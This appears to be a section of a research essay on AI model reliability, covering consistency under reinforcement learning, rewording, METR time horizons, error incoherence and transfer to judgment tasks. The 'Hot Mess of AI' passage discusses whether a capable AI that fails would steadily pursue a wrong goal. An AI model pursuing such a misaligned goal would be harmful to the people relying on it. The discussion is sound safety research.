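Consistency matters less if a model can warn its user when it is about to fail. Recent models, especially Claude models, were much better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling which tasks they would fail. On τ-bench, most models' confidence predicted their failures no better than chance. Reasoning models had no significant advantage in predictability on GAIA.

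### Consistency as training proceeds

Comparisons of finished models mix reasoning training with everything else that changed between them. A more direct test follows one model through reinforcement learning and measures its consistency along the way. The training run by Yue and colleagues, in which a 7-billion-parameter model practised on competition mathematics, allows a rough version of this test. Dividing pass@1 by pass@256 gives the model's average success rate on the problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, because the problems it never solved add nothing to pass@1. On new problems, the result is:

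| Training steps | Average success rate on problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 150 | 37% |
| 300 | 41% |
| 450 | 44% |

Training roughly tripled the model's chance of repeating a success, and about three-quarters of the improvement came in the first 150 steps. A small part of the improvement arose because the calculation excluded problems that the model no longer solved after training. Dividing by the original coverage throughout would give a final figure of 41%.

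The same run could lower the model's measured outcome consistency. If the model's successes were spread evenly over the problems it could solve, its outcome consistency score would fall from 0.65 to 0.37 as training raised its success rate on those problems from 15% to 44%. But the successes were probably not spread evenly. Yue and colleagues found that on Minerva, more problems were nearly always solved and more were never solved, and a split like that would raise outcome consistency.

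Cheng and colleagues also found mostly higher consistency after reasoning training. For their Qwen model, the average success rate on problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 75% to 90% on MATH500 and from 17% to 40% on AIME 2024. But their Gemma model's rate on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, fell from 57% to 24%, even though the model could solve a wider range of problems.

These runs support the claim that reinforcement learning makes models more consistent, at least on problems like those in training. They also suggest that consistency improves quickly at first and then more slowly. But neither set of figures shows how consistency changes over a training run that is hundreds of times larger and includes agent tasks.

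### Rewording the question

Users rarely type exactly the same request twice, so consistency across wordings may matter more in practice than consistency across repeated runs of the same prompt. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (*Same Question, Different Answers*, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500.

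GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new versions. The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then used GPT-4.1-mini and a separate language model to remove any whose meaning had changed. People checked about 1,250 pairs and judged that the two versions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The tested models answered without random sampling, so any change in the answer was due to the change in wording.

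Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. The main measure is the mismatch rate, the share of questions on which a model's result for the original wording differs from its most common result across all the wordings. On TruthfulQA, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the same accuracy on the original wording as by majority vote, yet its mismatch rate was 23%, because as many questions went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

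Larger models were more consistent, though not on every kind of question. On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a mismatch rate of 17.7% and an accuracy of 62.7%, while the largest, with 32 billion, had a mismatch rate of 4.1% and an accuracy of 94.2%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the mismatch rate was higher for the largest model (15.0%) than for the smallest (9.1%). None of the six Qwen3 models answered more than 5% of those questions correctly, so most of the mismatches were between a wrong answer and declining to answer.

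The test most relevant to reasoning compared all six Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Averaged over the four benchmarks, thinking made the models more accurate and more consistent across wordings, but considerable instability remained. Like other on/off comparisons, the experiment measures the effect of writing a chain of thought, not the effect of reasoning training.

Much of the gain in consistency may follow from the gain in accuracy. Five of the 13 models scored between 94% and 95% on the original GSM8K questions: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and the two largest Qwen3 models. Their mismatch rates were all between 2.7% and 4.1%, and each gave at least one conflicting result on 15% to 17% of the problems. These models were about equally consistent despite having different developers and training. On this benchmark, there is little sign that one developer's methods improve consistency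 more than another's, apart from their effect on accuracy.

Faulty rewordings could explain part of the remaining instability. If a few percent of the rewordings changed the meaning, a problem with several rewordings would have a fair chance of including a faulty one. All five of those models also lost a similar amount of accuracy on the reworded problems, 4.3 to 5.6 points, which would be expected if some problems had become harder or unanswerable for all of them. But stricter checking of the rewordings did not change the researchers' conclusions.

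### Thinking about trick questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) compared two frontier models with thinking on and off, using 100 questions that should be easy for an adult but invite a hasty answer. One question is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away to have a boat repaired. The short distance suggests walking, but the boat has to get there too.

The table gives accuracy, the share of questions that a model got right on every run, and accuracy on a Chinese translation (all in %, with thinking off → on):

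| Model | Accuracy | Right on every run | Accuracy in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 → 80.3 | 71 → 74 | 83.3 → 80.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7 → 74.0 | 63 → 64 | 70.7 → 65.7 |

Thinking added about 3 points of accuracy to each model in English. Claude Opus 4.6's consistency rose by about as much, but the number of questions GPT-5.4 answered correctly on every run rose by only one, so most of its gain was on questions it still sometimes got wrong. On the Chinese version of the questions, both models did worse with thinking on, so the benefit is not reliable across languages.

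All these differences are small. Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, but the totals are 300 answers to 100 questions, which implies three answers per question. A model is more likely to be right three times out of three than ten out of ten, so the consistency figures are probably higher than ten runs would have given.

The small numbers also make results for individual question types hard to interpret. Tang found that thinking lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and suggests that longer deliberation can lead a model to abandon a correct first answer. With five questions of each type and three runs, that drop is four answers out of 15. On questions that depend on the exact scope of a word, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered Claude's by 20. Only two of the 20 types showed a gain of at least 20 points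 in both models: questions where the literal reading misses a hint or a request, and questions that contain their own answer.

The difference between generations of models was much larger than the difference between settings. GPT-4o got 27 questions right on every run, while GPT-5.4 with thinking off got 63. Reasoning training is only one possible cause of that improvement. The more accurate model was not always the more consistent one. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.4 with thinking off, but it got 58 questions right on every run, compared with 63 for GPT-5.4.

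### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, presents a benchmark designed to measure consistency on tasks that models can already do. It has 544 simple questions, some with images, in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in the foreground have no steam rising from them. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers correctly across both the variants and repeated runs.

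On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than it would be if mistakes were independent of one another. Assuming each question was run four times, a model must give 16 correct answers to get a whole family right. With independent mistakes, a model that is right 97% of the time would do so for only 61% of families. The leading models' mistakes must therefore cluster in a minority of families, which makes them partly predictable.

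Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning effort helped much less with images than with text and symbols. This is plausibly because a model that has misread a picture will reason from the misreading however long it thinks. The result supports the claim that reasoning improves consistency on text, but better image perception probably has to come from other parts of training.

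One comparison covered 12 representative models of different strength from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model could solve at least 98.5% of the families when a single success was enough, but the share they solved consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A test that counted any success would have rated these models as nearly equal.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore lower than they would be on an ordinary set of easy questions, which would include many that no model ever gets wrong.

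Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models have improved significantly on the benchmark over six months. The way the questions were selected somewhat exaggerates this improvement. The questions are ones that at least some of the five older models used in the selection had failed, occasionally by bad luck, which lowers those models' scores. Newer models were not used in the selection, so their scores are not lowered in the same way.

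### Whether more capability is enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention, despite the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They accept that a model that succeeds on every attempt is perfectly consistent, and that it can be certain of success and always be right. But current models are well short of perfect on realistic agent tasks, and the field keeps writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter, since one may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its owner can identify and fix, while the other fails on a different set each time.

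Humanity's First Exam supports the reply, since the leading models fell well short of perfect consistency even at 97% accuracy. But it also supports the objection more than the reply implies, because small gains in accuracy near 100% bring large gains in consistency. If mistakes were independent, raising the success rate from 96% to 98% would raise the chance of 16 correct answers in a row from 52% to 72%. So if reasoning-trained models keep approaching 100% on a kind of task, they will become much more consistent on it, whether or not anyone aims for that.

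It is less clear whether reinforcement learning alone will take them that far. With the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 of its answers are right, so the training signal weakens as the model becomes more dependable. All 16 are right about 19% of the time at a success rate of 90%, and about 85% of the time at 99%.

Some signal remains, because a rare failure gets a large weight when it is sampled. One wrong answer among 16 has an advantage of about −3.9, compared with −0.58 for each wrong answer when 12 of the 16 are wrong. Developers can also catch more failures by sampling more answers. With 512 attempts per problem, as in one of the *BroRL* runs, a model with a 99% success rate would have a more than 99% chance of failing at least once. This takes far more compute per problem, and most of it goes into generating correct answers.

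Developers could also reward consistency directly. With an ordinary reward for each correct answer, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% on one task adds no more reward than raising it from 10% to 19% on another, although the first change raises the chance of ten successes in a row from 35% to 90% and the second leaves it near zero. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that developers make reliability an explicit goal. They point out that calibration and safety have improved noticeably in recent models while consistency has improved little. They suspect that developers trained for calibration and safety on purpose, though they cannot confirm this from outside the companies. If they are right, consistency has improved slowly more because of what developers have chosen to reward than because of any limit on what reasoning training can achieve.

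## Reliability on long tasks and long chains of reasoning

Small differences in consistency matter most on long tasks because there are more steps at which a model can fail. If a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing falls to 80% after about 22 steps and to 50% after about 69.

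Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chosen probability s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long. In general, that length doubles each time the error rate halves. A model's accuracy on short questions can therefore seem to level off while the length of task it can finish is still growing fast.

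The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never corrects its mistakes, but none of these assumptions holds for real models.

### Counting steps with and without thinking

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can carry out a plan it is given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model then received words, looked up their values and kept a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

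In one experiment, the models received a single word per turn and had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. That corresponds to an average success rate of about 95% per turn, well below its first-turn rate. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

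The decline came partly from the growing length of the conversation and partly from the models' own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Models made more new errors as the number of errors in the history increased, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large non-reasoning models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they also got worse when it did. One explanation is that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a series of errors with another error.

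Qwen3 models with thinking on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern and more focused on getting the task right. Or they may work out each turn afresh because the software removes their earlier chains of thought. Non-thinking models also did better when the researchers removed earlier parts of the conversation, so some of the benefit does not depend on reasoning training. Telling those models to check their answers helped less.

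A second experiment put all the words into one turn. The researchers looked for the largest number of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, answering directly | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

R1 completed more than 25 times as many steps as V3, which shares its base model, but reasoning training explains only part of that difference. V3 had to answer without writing anything down, and non-reasoning models managed many more steps when the researchers asked them for a chain of thought. Taking a majority vote over several answers brought only marginal gains.

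For the thinking models, assuming a constant error rate, the formula gives an accuracy per step of about 99.8% for Gemini's limit of 120 steps and about 99.99% for GPT-5's limit of 2,176. GPT-5's limit is 18 times as long, though its accuracy per step is less than 0.2 percentage points higher. These are accuracies after any corrections, since a model can catch a mistake in its chain of thought before it answers.

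An agent with access to a computer would write a short program to add the numbers. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including GAIA.

### Time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

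chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent has an even chance of success, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of success, is h ÷ 4^(1/β). Both horizons are task lengths, not the time the agent spends, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

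In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Early in 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR gives these doubling times for the two versions:

| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
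| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row reuses the original estimates for the oldest models. The newer tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes recent progress look faster. The estimated growth rate therefore depends somewhat on which tasks METR chooses.

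METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though they still fell short of people on work that calls for judgment. The reported doubling time is about 110 days, which lies between the two recent rates from Time Horizon 1.1. Growth had neither slowed, as some forecasters expected, nor clearly sped up.

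Reasoning-trained models account for much of the rise since 2024. On the newer tasks, GPT-4o had a 50% horizon of about 5 minutes, and o3, which OpenAI released 11 months later, had one of about two hours. METR therefore measured a roughly 24-fold increase, while the original trend would have produced a little over a threefold increase in that time. Reasoning training may not be the only difference between the two models.

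Estimates of individual models' time horizons are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of its abilities. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

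The rate of growth is better supported than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measured doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger contractors, a possible bias that remains untested.

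### From even odds to 80%

If a model made errors at a constant rate, its 50% horizon would be ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.8) ≈ 3.1 times its 80% horizon, whatever the rate. The measured ratios are larger. The figures below are METR's measurements, as reported by METR, by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* (for o3 and GPT-5), and by The Decoder in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% figure is from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and the 80% figure is from the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

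| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 20 min | 4.3 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | 4 h | 4 |

A ratio above 3.1 means that the success rate falls more slowly with task length than it would if the chance of error were the same at every step. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for a model. Suppose it makes an error on 1% of steps in half its tasks and on 10% of steps in the other half. Its average success rate then drops to 80% after about 4 steps and to 50% after about 17, a ratio of 4.1. The average falls quickly at first because of failures on the hard tasks, then more slowly because most of the remaining successes are on easy ones. A model that corrects its mistakes could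 also produce a larger ratio.

METR's description of GPT-5 supports the first explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon of about two hours is therefore a poor guide to whether GPT-5 will succeed on any particular two-hour task. It also makes GPT-5 look less consistent than it was, because its failures came largely from tasks it could not do at all.

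METR reports that the 80% and 50% horizons have grown at very similar rates, which matters for the claim about consistency. Nathan Witkin, who strongly criticizes the measurements in *Against the METR graph*, agrees. Individual models follow the trend much less closely. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon roughly tripled and the 80% horizon rose ninefold. Much of this unevenness may be noise, since the original confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to 21 hours. The comparison also mixes results from the two sets of tasks.

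When the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, success on tasks of any fixed length goes up. GPT-5 had an 80% chance of completing a 25-minute task, while a curve through the two horizon figures for Mythos Preview gives it about a 97% chance. This partly answers Marcus, who objects that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. But Marcus is right about the level of reliability. At its 80% horizon of four hours, Mythos Preview would still fail one task in five, and many employers would want far better than that before leaving it unsupervised.

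METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to look similar. Estimates from the fitted curves would not easily replace a measurement, since they put the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes for Mythos Preview and 7 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5.

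*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. A curve fitted to METR's data implies that METR's own contractors would complete only 22% of 16-hour tasks. The post proposes a different horizon, the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the contractors. For GPT-5 that was about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon, and across models this measure doubled every 1.9 months. However, METR has played down the contractors' success rates because the contractors had too little incentive to finish the long tasks. Someone whose job depended on a 16-hour task would presumably complete it more than 22% of the time, so the comparison probably overstates how reliable the models are relative to people.

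### Repeated mistakes and scattered ones

A long chain of thought is itself a series of steps in which errors can build up. In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined what kind of errors result. Their interest was in safety. They wanted to know whether a very capable AI that fails will steadily pursue a wrong goal or behave erratically. To tell the two apart, they used a standard formula from statistics:

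error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour, such as a tendency to pick the same wrong option every time. Variance is the scatter of individual attempts around that average. The researchers generally put each question to the same model at least 30 times, with different random seeds. For the multiple-choice tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They then calculated

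error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

over a set of questions. A value of 0 means that the model always makes the same mistakes, and a value of 1 means that all its error comes from inconsistency.

This is a share of the error, so it can rise while the error itself falls. The simplest case is a test that a model passes with probability p. With a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence is therefore p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p, which is just the success rate. Three hypothetical models with ten tasks show what follows:

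| Model | Error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves eight tasks, never the other two | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Solves each task 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Solves each task 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The third model is better than the second in every way a user would notice. It makes a quarter as many errors and varies less between attempts. Its incoherence is higher only because the repeated part of its error has shrunk proportionally more than the scattered part.

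Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, all of which reasoned before answering. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests (GPQA and MMLU), repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and questions about the models' own attitudes to AI safety. For SWE-bench, they scored each of a program's tests as in the formula above. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a measure based on the probabilities of the options, which also reflects variation among wrong answers. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

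On every task, errors were more incoherent on the questions the models reasoned about longest. For SWE-bench, the researchers counted actions instead of tokens, and errors were also more incoherent on tasks that took more actions. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time.

Difficulty explains part of this, since models think longer about harder questions. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question that were longer than the median with those that were shorter. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. This suggests that an unusually long chain of thought is a warning sign, though it does not show that length causes scattered mistakes, because a model may write more on an attempt that has already gone wrong.

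Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions at every difficulty level, but the effect of size on incoherence depended on difficulty. The remaining errors became less incoherent with size on easy questions, while incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the results were noisy. Bias fell at about the same rate at every level, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions, so it made up a larger share of the error there.

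In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as the models learning the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, but the survey measured people's opinions rather than actual behaviour.

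One of two methods that reduced incoherence was giving a model a larger thinking budget, which lowered it slightly in every case except Sonnet 4. A larger budget gives a model more room on every question, which probably lets it backtrack and correct itself more often. The finding about long attempts concerns attempts that are unusually long for their particular question, so the two results need not conflict.

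Averaging over attempts had a larger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each made up half the error, averaging 32 answers would cut incoherence from 50% to about 3%. Agents usually cannot use this method, because actions such as sending an email or deleting a file cannot be repeated and averaged.

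From these results, Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure is too indirect to give that conclusion much support. As the third hypothetical model shows, a model can have high incoherence simply because it has stopped repeating its mistakes, and a small amount of consistent error may still do great harm. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers train a model towards a badly specified goal, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors shrink.

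The finding is also less general than it may appear. METR's description of GPT-5 implies that variance made up at most about 17% of the model's error on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, because most of that error came from tasks it always failed. The difference may be partly because METR scores whole tasks, whereas Hägele and colleagues scored a program's individual tests. All the commercial and open models Hägele and colleagues tested were reasoning during the experiments, so the results cannot show whether reasoning training itself makes errors more or less incoherent.

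### Long tasks at work

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most work does not. Some of the best evidence on how agents handle real assignments comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026. It estimates how often agents completed the research tasks that OpenAI's staff handed to them, without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
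|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Here too, success fell more slowly with task length than it would with a constant error rate. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so 46% would drop to 21%, but the agents achieved 35%.

The kind of work made more difference than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the rates were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents also needed close supervision because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to fix.

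These results are far below what METR's benchmark would suggest for models with a horizon of a working week. Naam calculates that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Naam also estimated METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The estimate for OpenAI was roughly nine hours, 33 times the real-world figure, and the estimate for Google was 41 times the real-world figure.

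Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers because they start with little background. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. At that rate, a nine-hour benchmark task would take an OpenAI researcher less than an hour, and the remaining gap would be about a factor of three.

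The rest may come from the difference between tidy and messy work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when their work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. As Witkin points out, citing METR's own list, METR's tasks involve no other people or agents, and few limit resources or penalize a single mistake. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the full range of economically valuable work.

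If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, it would matter only for about 18 months, the time that about five doublings take at the latest pace. Naam's more important argument is that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two success rates for each month, and treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives these horizons:

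| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, nearly as fast as on the benchmark. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. If the estimate is right, agents at OpenAI became much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but not much more dependable on short ones. That would fit Naam's argument and contradict METR's finding that the two horizons grow together.

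The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, however, because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 20 minutes. The tasks were also changing, because researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September. If tasks of a given length became harder between March and October, the agents improved by more than their success rates show. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed, but fixing them leaves out much of what makes the work difficult.

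## Where the gains do not carry over

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks that a program can grade, because they are easy to train on and to turn into benchmarks. The fourth premise is that the gains also extend to the tasks people care about, many of which have no automatic check. That could happen because training on mathematics and code also improves a model at other tasks (transfer), or because developers find a way to reward those tasks directly.

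### One training set, two directions

Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems and also tested both on other kinds of task. On many of these, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. Qwen's pass@1 rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on programming contests, graduate-level science and the planning puzzle BoxNet, while Gemma's fell by about 2 points or less on each.

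Gemma also gained much less than Qwen in mathematics, presumably because Google had already tuned it. That could explain why Gemma had little improvement to carry over, but not why it got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help in every other area.

The theory that Cheng and colleagues use to explain coverage also covers transfer. Training changes how often the model picks each strategy on the training problems, and part of that change spills over to similar problems. For a single training problem, the rule is

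new chance of a strategy ∝ old chance × (change on the training problem)^c

where c measures how closely the model's internal representations of the two problems overlap. Suppose a model tries algebra on a training problem 20% of the time and trial and error 80% of the time, and only algebra works. Training raises algebra to 80% and cuts trial and error to 20%, which are changes by factors of 4 and ¼. On a new problem where the model starts with the same habits and c is 0.5, the factors shrink to 2 and ½. The weights become 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.8 × ½ = 0.4, so the model now picks each strategy half the time.

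Suppose training raises a model's chance of choosing algebra over trial and error from 20% to 50%. The model is then more likely to choose a working method on a new problem that algebra can solve, but on one that only trial and error can solve, its chance of doing so falls from 80% to 50%. The same training can produce a different result in a base model that starts with different tendencies.

Imitation also caused forgetting, usually more than reinforcement learning did. The researchers trained both models on 40,000 worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma then got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. Qwen, whose own outputs were closer to the solutions, lost less and even beat the reinforcement-trained models on GPQA Diamond. According to the theory, reinforcement learning keeps every well-supported strategy that passes the check, whereas imitation keeps only those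 in the examples.

One remedy is to train on a wider range of tasks, so that a new task is more likely to resemble one in training. Commercial developers surely do this on a far larger scale than a 200-step experiment with one or two subjects. But it works only where they have something to reward, and the programming result suggests that training on a new subject mainly improves performance on that subject.

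### Tasks that only people can judge

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, probably the same task, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September.

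Models are nevertheless improving at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably clear that bar without being one METR would use.

The usual explanation for the weak results is that automatic rewards are scarce for such work. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used about 5.3 million rewards, each of which a program could calculate with very little computation. If a researcher needed an hour to judge each evaluation design, the same number of rewards would take about 2,700 working years. Choosing a research direction is even harder to reward, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

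METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) fits this explanation. Agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as finding security flaws or making code faster. They were much weaker at work that required strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent. But tasks that are hard to check may also be hard for other reasons, since they often depend on unwritten knowledge and experts disagree about the answers.

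These results compare current models with people and don't show how reasoning-trained models compare with non-reasoning ones. The closest evidence on that question is still GDPval-AA, where judges slightly preferred the documents that models wrote with thinking on. Better evidence may come slowly, because a shortage of easy ways to check the work makes it harder to measure models as well as to train them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

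### Everyday inference

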